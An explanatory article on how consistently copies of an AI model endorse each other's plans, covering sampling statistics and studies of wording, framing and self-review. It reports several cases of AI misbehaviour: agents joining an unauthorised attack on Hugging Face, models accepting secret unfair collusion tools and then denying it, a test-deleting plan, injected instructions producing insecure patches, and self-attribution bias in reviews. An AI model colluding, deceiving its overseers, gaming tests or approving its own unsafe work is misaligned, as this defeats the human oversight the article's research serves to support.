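# How consistently AI models endorse plans across contexts and instances

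## What does it mean for one instance to endorse another's plan?

A large language model generates text using billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Developers can run many copies of the same model at once. Each running copy is an instance, with its own conversation or task, and it sees nothing of what the others see unless a person or software passes it along. Because all the instances have the same weights, one might expect each to endorse plans that the others write. AI safety researchers study how far this holds because they are concerned about collusion, in which instances help each other pursue a goal that their developers or users have forbidden or would not accept.

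Developers have a more practical reason to care, because they already hand work from one instance to another. In a 2026 engineering post on agents that build whole applications, Anthropic describes clearing an agent's memory when a task grows long and starting a fresh agent with a file containing its predecessor's state and next steps. The post also describes pairing an instance that writes software with one that judges it. Before each stretch of work, the first instance proposed what it would build and how to test it, the second reviewed the proposal, and they revised it until they agreed. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that logs everything an agent has done, so that a new process can resume from the last event after a crash. For these systems to work safely, an instance that receives a plan must accept it if it is sound and object if it is bad.

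### Weights, context and sampling

The word "copy" is ambiguous when applied to AI models. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) distinguish the model, which is the abstract function that an architecture and its weights define; the physical instance, which is a processor running that function at a given time; and the virtual instance, which is the model as it takes part in a single conversation. The virtual instance is what matters for questions about plans, because conversations do not correspond one-to-one with hardware. Successive turns of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California, and a single processor may serve many conversations at once.

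One instance differs from another in its context, which is everything it has received or written so far, including instructions, notes, tool results and its own earlier reasoning. Beckmann and Butlin's account of how models process text helps explain why context so strongly affects whether an instance endorses a plan. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At every layer, the model stores keys that index the information each token carries and values that hold that information. At each later token, it forms queries, matches them against the stored keys and mixes the best-matching values into its current computation. In Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 such links to earlier positions (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 positions). A remark in an earlier instance's notes can therefore directly affect whether the next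 instance endorses the plan.

The computation ends in a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the software then draws the next token at random. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) sets out the usual rule for the draw:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can choose. Suppose an instance must answer yes or no in one token, and at T = 1 the chance of yes is 0.8, which is odds of four to one. Halving the temperature squares the odds, to sixteen to one, and yes rises to 0.94. As T approaches zero the likelier token always wins. The same weights with the same context can look wavering or resolute, then, depending on a dial. (When a model reasons at length before it answers, the 0.8 is a sum over all the lines of reasoning that end in yes, each with its own chance.)

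Setting the temperature to zero should make identical copies of a model behave identically, but in practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 Thinking Machines article by Horace He, describes an experiment in which the open-weight model Qwen3-235B was asked for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. It produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the answers diverged further after that. The article traces the split to the load on the server. The number of requests a processor handles together affects the order in which it adds numbers, and because computers round after each addition, a different order gives a slightly different sum. When Horace He replaced the routines responsible with ones that always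 add in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

This numerical variation matters more when the verdict on a plan is a close call. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that it has a negligible effect on tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and a significant one between 0.2 and 0.8. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), 1,000 responses from OpenAI's 4o-mini to one prompt, all with the same random seed, formed a tree in which about 95% of the nodes had a single continuation, so the responses diverged at only a small share of points. An instance that is nearly certain about a plan will probably give the same verdict on any machine, but an undecided one can change its verdict depending on how many other people are using the server. In a long piece of reasoning, a single early difference may be enough to change the verdict.

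### Approving a plan, continuing it, arriving at it

Suppose an instance working on software writes a plan to delete the failing tests so that all the remaining ones pass. Researchers can test whether other instances of the model endorse that plan in several ways, and studies that use different methods can seem to contradict each other when they have measured different things.

The most direct method is to show the plan to a fresh instance and ask whether it is acceptable, or whether someone should carry it out. This measures endorsement, meaning a stated judgement. To measure continuation, a researcher can place the instance in the middle of the job, with half the tests already deleted and its predecessor's notes in its context, and watch what it does next without asking for an opinion. To measure independent arrival, the researcher gives many fresh instances the same broken software without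 showing them a plan, and counts how many come up with the idea of deleting the tests on their own.

What a model says about a plan can differ from whether it continues the plan, much as people's words and actions can differ. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows economists' distinction between stated and revealed preferences. A model's stated preferences are the principles it gives when a prompt asks in general terms, and its revealed preferences are the pattern of its choices in concrete situations. *Mind the Gap* (2026), reviewing earlier work, notes that the two often diverge in language models too. Some experiments measure only actions. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) instructs an agent in simulated stock trading either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions, and measures drift by how much money the agent has put into stocks that serve the goal and how much into stocks that work against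 it. An agent could score badly on this measure and still explicitly reject the drift if asked.

In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, about 700 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two of the evaluation group's staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, describes agents that recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway. The number of participants therefore shouldn't be read as the number of agents that judged the plan acceptable.

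Two instances can endorse each other's plans without writing the same plan, because there are usually many acceptable plans. If a model is equally likely to write any of ten plans, two instances working alone will produce the same one 10% of the time (in general, the sum of the squared probabilities of the plans). Yet each might approve of any of the ten 95% of the time, in which case their verdicts on a given plan would agree about 90% of the time. A model can also fail to endorse what it wrote, because writing and judging are separate tasks. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked models to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, then gave each model its own rewritten question. A model could rewrite the question successfully and then fail to pick "none of the above".

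When separate instances choose the same option, people disagree about what that shows. *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, an online write-up, describes a test in which models tried to match each other's answers without communicating. One objection to it was that the matches reflect shared bias and that the models are not thinking about each other. The cause is irrelevant to counting matches, but it matters for predicting whether they would persist if the options changed.

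### How often two instances agree

The agreement rate is the chance that two instances give the same verdict on the same plan. Let p be the chance that an instance endorses the plan in a given context. If two instances get that same context and sample independently, both say yes with chance p² and both say no with chance (1−p)², so they agree with chance

p² + (1−p)² = 1 − 2p(1−p).

The、probability p varies from context to context. Let m be the average of p over the contexts in which the plan might come up. A single yes-or-no verdict from a randomly chosen context has variance m(1−m), which the law of total variance splits into two parts. The variation within contexts is the average of p(1−p) and comes from chance in the sampling. The variation between contexts is the variance of p. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) apply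 the same split to test scores, with questions in place of contexts. Wang points out that language models are unusually well suited to this analysis because a model can start afresh each time, whereas a person cannot completely forget an earlier answer.

Call the between-context share r. It equals the variance of p divided by m(1−m), which leaves m(1−m)(1−r) for the variation within contexts. Putting that in place of p(1−p) above gives the average agreement rate of two instances that share a context:

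1 − 2m(1−m)(1−r)

Statisticians call r the intraclass correlation. It equals the correlation between the verdicts of two instances in the same context. If the two instances get different contexts, each picked at random, they agree with probability 1 − 2m(1−m), which does not depend on r.

Suppose two models each endorse a plan 80% of the time. The first endorses it with probability 0.8 in every context, while the second always endorses it in 80% of contexts and never in the rest.

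| | p = 0.8 everywhere | Always in 80% of contexts, never in 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Average endorsement, m | 80% | 80% |
| Between-context share, r | 0 | 1 |
| Two instances in one context agree | 68% | 100% |
| Both approve | 64% | 80% |
| After one approval, a second instance in the same context rejects | 20% | 0% |
| Two instances in different random contexts agree | 68% | 68% |

These models have the same average approval rate but pose quite different risks. If a bad plan needs two approvals, the first model lets it through 64% of the time and the second 80%, and the gap widens with each further approval required. Asking again in the same context sometimes catches the first model's mistake but never the second's. The second model is more predictable, though, because a developer who works out which contexts lead it to approve bad plans knows when to expect those approvals, while the first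 model could approve a bad plan in any context.

The agreement rate is also hard to interpret without m. If a model approves a plan 2% of the time in every context, its agreement rate is 96%, but nearly all of that agreement comes from cases where both instances refuse the plan.

To measure r, a researcher has to ask several times in each of several contexts, because one verdict per context gives only m. The number of repeats needed depends on r. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models (2026)* uses the same ratio to compare set-ups of AI agents, and gives the reliability of an average over n runs, meaning the share of the variance in those averages that reflects real differences, as nr/(1 + (n−1)r). If r is 0.5, one run has a reliability of 0.5 and an average over five runs has a reliability of 0.83. The paper also warns that a run can finish without any genuine attempt at the task, and that counting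 such runs with the rest makes the variance split misleading. The same problem applies to verdicts on plans, since an instance that answered "no" without reading the plan would look like a dissenter.

A set of weights also has no fixed r, since temperature alone can change it. Miller gives an example with one-token answers in which p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the variance within them is 1/6, so r is one third, and two instances in a shared context would agree two times in three. At temperature zero, every p above one half becomes 1 and every p below it becomes 0. The average stays at one half, but r rises to 1 and the instances always agree, leaving aside the server effects. In Miller's other example, p is spread evenly between one third and 1, and temperature zero also raises the average, from 67% to 75%. A study run at temperature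 zero may therefore find near-perfect agreement that would not appear at ordinary settings.

The choice of what to hold fixed matters as much. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small, now old OpenAI models pick the better of two answers, 50 times for each of 29 questions. GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on 8 questions, but on 8 others more than a fifth of its verdicts differed from its majority verdict, so real models seem to fall somewhere between the two columns of the table. However, Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers from trial to trial, and the answer shown first won the majority on 21 of the 29 questions. Order is part of the model's context, so some of what looks like chance in those figures is a difference between contexts.

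## Does a model give the same verdict when it is asked again?

Because a model's answers vary from sample to sample, one can ask it the same question many times and take the most common answer. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced this method, called self-consistency decoding, for reasoning problems in 2022. The model produces a separate line of reasoning for each answer. Voting tends to help in arithmetic because wrong solutions are spread over many numbers, while right ones all reach the same number. Yes-or-no verdicts on a plan lack that advantage because all the wrong verdicts on a given plan are the same.

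Suppose each sample has a 60% chance of approving a certain bad plan. The majority of 11 samples then approves it 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 samples 98% of the time. Repeating the larger vote would nearly always give the same wrong result. If the chance were 40% per sample, the same vote would reject the plan just as reliably. A stable majority shows which verdict the model gives more often, but someone still has to check by other means whether that verdict is right.

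Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error comes from this kind of scatter. They split error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the spread of single answers around that average. They call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". For a yes-or-no verdict, the split can be calculated using squared error. If approval counts as 1 and rejection as 0, and the model approves a plan it ought to reject with probability p, the average squared error is p, the squared bias is p² and the variance is p(1−p), so variance's share is 1−p. Error-incoherence can therefore be high simply because mistakes are rare. A model that approves the plan 10% of the time has an error-incoherence of 90%, and one that approves it 90% of the time has an error-incoherence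 of 10%, although the variance is 0.09 in both cases.

The experiments used Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, all now old, with at least 30 samples per question. The tasks were science and general-knowledge tests, software repair and questions about AI safety. Variance made up more of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held even among samples for the same question. When the researchers split them at the median reasoning length, the longer half was more incoherent and about equally accurate. Among the Qwen3 models, larger ones were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less so on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy.

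Hägele and colleagues also collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each question in a science test and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to group size, but bias didn't change. The researchers note that averaging is impractical for an agent during a task, because it usually can't undo an action and try again. Asking for several verdicts on a plan before anyone acts on it is much easier.

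These results only partly apply to plans. Each sample on the multiple-choice tests used a different random set of worked examples, so some of the measured variance is variation between contexts. Measuring bias also requires a known right answer, which many questions about plans lack. For open-ended safety questions, the researchers could measure only how much the answers varied. When they asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it responded differently in nearly every sample.

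### The same prompt, sampled again

Recent models mostly give the same answer when asked again to choose between two clearly stated courses of action. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) built 50 clinical dilemmas in which physicians judged both options defensible, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient against the patient's will. They put each case to twelve models ten times at temperature 1. Eleven of the models gave the same answer all ten times on at least half of the cases. The median model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten on 82% of the cases.

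Physicians disagreed far more. On 24 of the 50 cases, neither option won more than 70% of the votes from a panel of 25. Chandak and colleagues found almost no relationship between how divided the panel was on a case and how inconsistent the models' verdicts were (an average correlation of −0.005). Ten copies of a model can all give the same verdict on a plan that would divide experts, so their agreement doesn't show that experts would agree.

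Finer scales leave more room for variation. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) put seven rating questions about healthcare scenarios to 19 model configurations, ten times per condition, on scales of five or seven points. Depending on the question, the most common rating made up a median of 63% to 84% of the answers. Many of the other ratings may have been only one point away, so the models were not necessarily less sure of their views. But a developer who asks copies of a model to score a plan from 1 to 7 should expect less exact agreement than if they were asked to approve or reject it.

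Requests for harmful help are closer to the bad plans that worry safety researchers. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 of them to four small open models (7 to 12 billion parameters) from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and another model labelled the answers as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label. The models were more consistent than this figure suggests, because one differing answer in 20 is enough for a request to count. On average, 94% to 97% of the answers to a request shared its most common label.

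At temperature 1 alone, with five samples per request, labels varied for 13% to 24% of requests. At temperature 0 they still varied for 5% to 12%, partly because the labelling model was inconsistent. The variation was concentrated in certain topics. For requests that Larsen sorted by keyword as involving copyright, the most common label covered 57% of answers on average, compared with 99% for self-harm, although there were only 15 requests of that kind. Instances are likely to disagree about a plan when the rule against it is vague.

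In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as agents on two benchmarks and found that newer models were more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Part of their reliability score measures whether an agent consistently succeeds or consistently fails when it repeats the same task. If p is its chance of success, they score this as (2p−1)², which equals twice the rate at which two attempts agree, minus one. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time scores only 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores zero. This evidence is indirect because it concerns success at tasks rather than verdicts on plans, but it gives no reason to expect inconsistent verdicts to disappear as models improve.

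### New wording and a new order

Small edits to a question change few verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B gave each post one of five verdicts on who was to blame. The researchers then removed a sentence, altered a trivial detail such as the weather, or added an irrelevant one. These edits changed 7.5% of verdicts.

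Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat this as mostly noise, since three runs on the unedited post failed to match on 4% to 13% of posts, depending on the model. That comparison overstates the role of noise, because it counts a post if any of the three runs differs, whereas the 7.5% for edited posts compares one new verdict with the majority of three. When there are two possible verdicts, one new run on an unedited post would differ from that majority only a third to two thirds as often as three runs fail to match. The three runs failed to match on 8.3% of posts on average, so the fair baseline is roughly 3% to 5.5%. Trivial edits probably do change a few more verdicts than chance alone would.

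*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports a similar result for full paraphrases. Its questions describe an incident that affects both a living subject and an object, and ask which to deal with first. A model rewrote the questions, two other models checked that the meaning was unchanged, and 262 pairs passed. Across four models, the researchers found no statistically reliable change in how often the models chose to deal with the living subject first. The test compared overall rates, so flips in opposite directions would cancel out.

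Models were less consistent on a much stricter test. For *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study of whether models notice text inserted into their own responses, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) first needed questions on which each model had a firm preference. They wrote 1,527 two-way questions on light subjects, such as tea or coffee, and reworded each one seven times. A question passed only if the model chose the same option all seven times. Gemini 3 Flash passed on 673 questions (44%), Claude Opus 4.5 on 652 (43%), Claude Haiku 4.5 on 494 (32%) and DeepSeek V3 on 346 (23%). These four were among the eight most consistent of the 22 models tested. The researchers dropped the other 14, which each passed on fewer than 327 questions (21%).

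Requiring seven matches in a row makes moderate consistency look poor. If a model gave its favoured answer 89% of the time on every question, independently of the wording, it would pass on 44% of them (0.89⁷). At 81%, it would pass on 23%. The filter accepted hedged answers that leaned one way, but it counted an answer that settled on neither option as a failure, even if the model never switched from one option to the other. The questions are also nearly a worst case for stability, because they ask about choices such as tea or coffee, where nobody has a strong reason to prefer one.

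Changing the order of the options affects verdicts more than it should, since the order carries no information. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) used deliberately ambiguous scenarios from the MoralChoice benchmark and found that reversing the options flipped 14.3% of a model's verdicts. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), a study of how models compare countries, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues asked every question in both orders and got the same winner both times in about 80% of trials. Many of the remaining 20% were presumably close calls, in which a slight bias towards one position was enough to decide the winner. Yagubyan's experiment with answer pairs, where the first answer usually won, fits the same pattern.

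*Consistency Is Not Validity* also shows that a model's verdicts can become more stable without its judgement improving. Training the model on moral arguments, with rewards it assigned itself, cut the flips from 14.3% to 6.6%. A separate test measured whether the model sided with whoever was telling the story, even when both parties to a conflict told it in turn. Training barely reduced this favouritism, from 45.3% to 44.0%. Placing a few randomly chosen examples in the prompt, with no training, cut the flips to 4.3% but slightly increased favouritism, to 48.8%, so a developer choosing among these three versions by stability alone would have picked the one that showed the most favouritism. Only examples picked for the purpose substantially improved both, reducing flips to 2.1% and favouritism to 26.8%.

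### The same act, described differently

Edits that keep the facts and change who tells the story have a much larger effect. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva retold the Reddit disputes without the forum's jargon, 21.3% of verdicts flipped in the first-person versions and 27.3% in the third-person versions. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which tended to make her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody, but three blamed him after the researchers replaced his closing question, which asked whether he was in the wrong, with a statement that he didn't think he was.

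The way a model is asked affects its verdict as much as the story does. On 100 unedited posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict flipped 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, flipped 22.5%. Giving the models only the post and letting them respond freely changed 55%. Part of that is measurement error, because another model sorted the free responses into categories and two human annotators agreed on only 66% of a sample. Models that reason at length before answering were no more consistent, with a flip rate of 19.4% across 1,200 posts and edited posts. Two companies using the same model to review the same plans could get noticeably different approvals if one asked for reasons first and the other asked for a decision first.

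Trhlik and colleagues kept a question the same but changed the task around it. Five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared 15 countries on six traits, including which had "better vibes" and which was more democratic. The models made these choices either with no stated purpose or while preparing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Each pair of countries came up 20 times per setting, in both orders. The researchers then compared every pair of settings for each model and trait. Of these 300 comparisons, 37% showed a statistically significant change in the choices. Sonnet 4.6's choices changed in 33 of its 60 comparisons, and Llama 3.1 8B's changed in 15.

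In the same study, the models weighed 50 outcomes against each other, and the researchers used the results to calculate exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region a model treated as equal to one life in another. The broad order of the outcomes stayed the same when the setting changed, but the exchange rates changed by a median factor of 2.47. Paraphrasing and temperature had far smaller effects.

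*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on harmful plans. Its agents played two four-player games, a bluffing card game and one in which players gather apples and must keep a shared river clean. An agent could accept or refuse a secret tool that it would share with one partner. One tool was a private message channel, and the other gave strategic hints, such as never to challenge the partner's bluffs. The standard offer explicitly described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players, and agents faced no penalty for refusing it.

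Ten of twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The four smallest, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, accepted all 4,000 of their offers, even though sampling was switched on. The other two models, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every time. Zeng and Rudzicz then reworded the offer, leaving out the word "unfair" and the talk of fighting other players but still saying that access would be private and exclusive. The two models that had refused accepted this version, as did four newer models in a follow-up.

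| Acceptance | Channel, called unfair | Channel, neutral | Hints, called unfair | Hints, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The rates come from 100 offers per cell for the two older models and 50 for the others. An agent could work out from the neutral offer that the tool is unfair, because only two of the four players can use the private channel. But the offer does not state this, and an agent might accept without realizing that the tool is unfair, especially in a game, where secret alliances may be part of the fun. The two original refusers did not accept everything offered in a neutral tone. When Zeng and Rudzicz offered them harmless tools in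 similar wording, open to all players, they accepted at most 37% of the time.

Zeng and Rudzicz removed one warning sign at a time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still refused everything when they removed only the "unfair" label or only the mention of the game's designer. Without the label, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate rose from 0% to 86% for the hints but stayed at 0% for the channel. Zeng and Rudzicz suggest that the models refuse once a prompt contains enough warning words, rather than weighing the tool's consequences by degrees, but they did not test the mechanism inside the models. Someone who wants copies of a model to join a harmful scheme would have no reason to include those words.

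When the wording stayed the same, the verdicts were often close to unanimous. In one test, the researchers offered Claude Opus 5 the channel as an unfair tool and added that an evaluator could inspect its decision. They made ten offers with each of five versions of the prompt, which differed in the players' names and the phrasing of that notice. Acceptance averaged 20%, with a standard deviation of 44.7 points across the versions. Those figures are possible only if Opus 5 accepted all ten offers in one version and none in the other four, so the between-context share r from the previous section is 1. A researcher who tried a single version would have seen perfect agreement and no sign that changing the names or phrasing could reverse the verdict.

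Four models that received the offer ten times in a row within the same conversation never changed their answer. When each new offer came with a stronger ethical argument, GPT-4.1's acceptance rate fell from 100% to 40% across 20 conversations. In each conversation where it switched to refusing, it did so abruptly and kept refusing, but the switches came at different points, so the average declined smoothly. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 kept accepting throughout.

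After the newer models had accepted a secret tool, Zeng and Rudzicz also asked them whether they had done so. The models denied it in 72 of 456 trials. Claude Sonnet 5 denied it every time the person asking could see only the model's own report, and in most such cases it also denied accepting fair tools. A developer who wants to know which instances endorsed a plan should therefore check the logged decisions rather than rely on asking the instances afterwards.

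### Missing preferences or poor measurement?

Researchers disagree about how to interpret verdicts that change with the wording of the question. The model may have no settled view of the plan and form one when asked, or it may have a view that the questions measure poorly.

People give inconsistent answers too, and few would conclude that they have no values. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that human moral judgements also shift with the order of scenarios and the wording of questions, and that nobody has settled whether models shift more. Consistency also depends on how values are measured. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), models' descriptions of their own values changed moderately when the prompt changed, while their choices in scenarios involving those values were highly stable. On this view, a researcher should ask for decisions in concrete cases, balance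 the order of the options, average over several wordings and treat the remaining variation as noise. Trhlik and colleagues describe earlier work by Mazeika and colleagues that took this approach with 23 models and 500 outcomes. It found coherent preferences, which were more coherent in larger models and held up under translation into seven languages.

Averaging should shrink noise, but it doesn't shrink the effect of context. Trhlik and colleagues repeated every comparison 20 times and, in their main test, excluded trials in which the order of options changed the answer, yet the differences between settings remained. All five models shifted towards countries of the Global South when writing a video script and towards the Global North when the prompt gave no setting. A prompt without a setting is therefore another context with its own slant, and there is no reason to treat the answer to it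 as the model's real opinion. The effect isn't confined to weak models either, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five.

Their experiment also has a weakness, because a video script and a news article have different audiences. A person who wrote both might choose different countries without changing their mind. This kind of explanation is less plausible for the secret-tools study, because the agent's role, its aims and the tool stayed the same and only the description changed.

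Verdicts flip most where they were already unstable, a finding both sides can cite. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured how much each model's verdicts varied on an unedited post and compared that with how often edits changed its verdict. The correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.49. Verdicts flipped 8.9% of the time on posts where the model blamed only the other party and 54.0% of the time on posts where it blamed nobody. This pattern would be expected if the models had firm views on clear cases and were nearly indifferent on the rest. In that case, "no preference" would be the correct measurement for many questions rather than a defect in the method.

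Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused the secret channel in all 100 offers under one description and accepted it in all 100 under the other. Near-indifference can't explain this, because a nearly undecided model would have wavered under at least one of the descriptions. The model seems instead to have had a firm response to each description and no single attitude to the tool. If so, better measurement will not uncover a hidden verdict on such a plan, and instances will agree about it to the extent that it is described to them in the same terms.

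## Does a model approve of the plans it would itself write?

The plans and scenarios in those experiments mostly came from researchers. When instances of one model hand work to each other, the model itself writes the plan. It can still reject that plan when asked to judge it, because it wrote the plan in response to the task and its own text so far, but judges it in response to the finished plan and a question about it.

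In the earlier example, a model might write the plan to delete failing tests 30% of the time, more often than any other plan, and still reject it nine times out of ten when asked whether it is acceptable. This may be because its instructions for writing the plan mention only getting the tests to pass, while the later question brings up acceptability. The model can also commit to a first step while writing, before the step's consequences appear in the text, but it sees both at once when judging the plan.

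*Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) described a simple way to measure the gap between what a model writes and what it approves. One prompt asks a model to produce something, such as a funnier version of a text, and a second asks the same model whether the result is correct. The model counts as consistent if it answers yes, so a model that always answers yes would be perfectly consistent. This problem also affects later work. The 2023 paper refined the rule by adding randomness to one of the two steps.

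### Twelve tests of self-consistency

Mancoridis and Hitzig, whose multiple-choice rewrites came up earlier, built twelve such tests. In each, one prompt has a model write text that meets a condition, and a second prompt asks the model whether the text meets it, without revealing that the model wrote it. Generator-evaluator self-consistency is the rate at which the model agrees that it does. The tests concern concepts, such as Bayes' rule or a drug interaction, that each model first had to identify as underlying a question from one of five benchmarks.

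Guessing gives a higher score on some tests than on others, so Mancoridis and Hitzig rescale the results:

adjusted rate = (observed rate − chance rate) / (1 − chance rate)

On a yes-or-no test, where the chance rate is 50%, an observed rate of 83% becomes a score of 0.66. A score of zero means the model did no better than guessing, and a negative score means it contradicted itself more often than random guessing would.

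The study tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral on 491 concepts and 3,951 cases. Newer models have since replaced all ten. Ten of the twelve tests are yes-or-no questions, and the table gives the observed rates for those ten tests, averaged over the models.

| What the model had to write | How often it then agreed that it had |
|---|---|
| A correct answer with correct reasoning | 83% |
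| A correct answer with wrong reasoning | 79% |
| A wrong answer with wrong reasoning | 90% |
| A correct answer with incomplete reasoning | 46% |
| A valid example of a concept | 94% |
| An invalid example of a concept | 83% |
| An example and attributes that all apply to it | 89% |
| An example and attributes that do not all apply | 96% |
| A list of true examples | 80% |
| Properties that the concept reliably has | 89% |

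Models differed widely on individual tests. GPT-4o accepted all of its own attribute lists, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 39% of its own. GPT-5 recognised 96% of its own invalid examples as invalid, and Mistral Large recognised 28% of its own. Each figure is based on only about 33 cases, but gaps this large are unlikely to come from chance. Mancoridis and Hitzig also reran 200 cases five times each. On average, 92% of a case's runs gave its most common result, so when a model rejects its own work, random variation between runs usually isn't the reason.

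A low score doesn't show which step went wrong. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the six-yard line in a soccer stadium as an example of a concept and listed attributes such as being clearly marked and strategically important. It then denied that the example had all of them. Either the list or the verdict was wrong. The 46% for incomplete reasoning is similarly ambiguous. The models may have overlooked gaps they had left on purpose or failed to leave any. If they overlooked the gaps, an instance reviewing a plan with a missing step could easily approve it.

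A high score is also ambiguous. "Yes" is the consistent answer in all ten yes-or-no tests, even when the question is whether the reasoning is wrong, so a model that tends to agree would score well. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not separated this tendency from real consistency. This matters for plans because such a model would approve someone else's plan as readily as its own.

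### The consistency dilemma

Developers have good reason to want a self-consistent model. If the writer and the reviewer apply the same standards, the reviewer's objections point to real faults in the plan rather than a change of standards. Mancoridis and Hitzig tested whether self-consistent models are also safer, using 215 clinician-confirmed mistakes that AI models had made in medical conversations. In one, a patient with known heart disease reported chest tightness, and the model discussed anxiety first and suggested emergency care only if certain symptoms appeared.

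The researchers sorted the mistakes by medical concept. For each model and concept, they compared the share of mistakes the model repeated with its self-consistency on that concept, controlling for its accuracy on medical exam questions. Across 440 model-concept pairs, higher self-consistency was associated with more repeated mistakes (a coefficient of 1.116 in a logistic model, p = 0.036). A 0.1 increase in self-consistency corresponds to about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake. They use the term "consistency dilemma" for the finding that the models whose reviews are easiest to interpret were also more prone to known errors.

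The evidence for the dilemma is weak. The association holds only between models, and the study tested few models. Within a single model, self-consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on it (a coefficient of 0.147, p = 0.66). The result also depends heavily on the incomplete-reasoning test. Without that test, the between-model coefficient falls to 0.617 and is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.24). This is odd, because a high score on the test should mean that a model detects omissions, and many of the medical mistakes are omissions. A general tendency to answer yes would fit the pattern better. Developers have no grounds in this study to treat self-consistency as a sign of safety, but the study doesn't establish that self-consistency causes mistakes.

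### The same patch in a different place

The second prompt in those tests presented the text as material to check. Software often asks for a review within the same conversation instead, right after the model has done the work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether this changes the verdict. A conversation with a model alternates between the user's turns and the model's turns, and they compared three formats:

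- In the baseline, the researchers put a piece of work in the user's turn of a new conversation and asked the model to rate it.
- In the previous-turn format, they put the same work in the model's own turn, as if it had just written it, and then asked for a rating. Text that someone inserts in this way is known as a prefill.
- In the same-turn format, the model produced the work and rated it in a single response.

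A model shows self-attribution bias if it rates work as safer or more correct when it appears in the model's own turn than in the baseline. Khullar and colleagues tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for this bias, the newest from August 2025. In one set of tasks, models fixed bugs in real software and rated whether their fixes were correct. In another, the researchers added instructions to make insecure changes, disguised as maintainers' comments in the code. They kept the cases in which the model obeyed, then asked it to rate the patch's security risk and say whether to approve it. Other tasks involved risky actions on a computer, such as responding to scam emails, and an office assistant that could leak confidential documents.

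In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch that followed the hidden instructions when the patch appeared as its own work. The bias also made models worse at telling good work from bad. In the baseline, GPT-5 rated a random working patch it had written above a random broken one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% in the previous-turn format and 89% in the same-turn format, mostly because ratings for broken patches rose. Ratings for working patches rose less.

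Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in the baseline but 0 when the leak was presented as its own action. Large changes in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason before it rated insecure code had no consistent effect on the bias.

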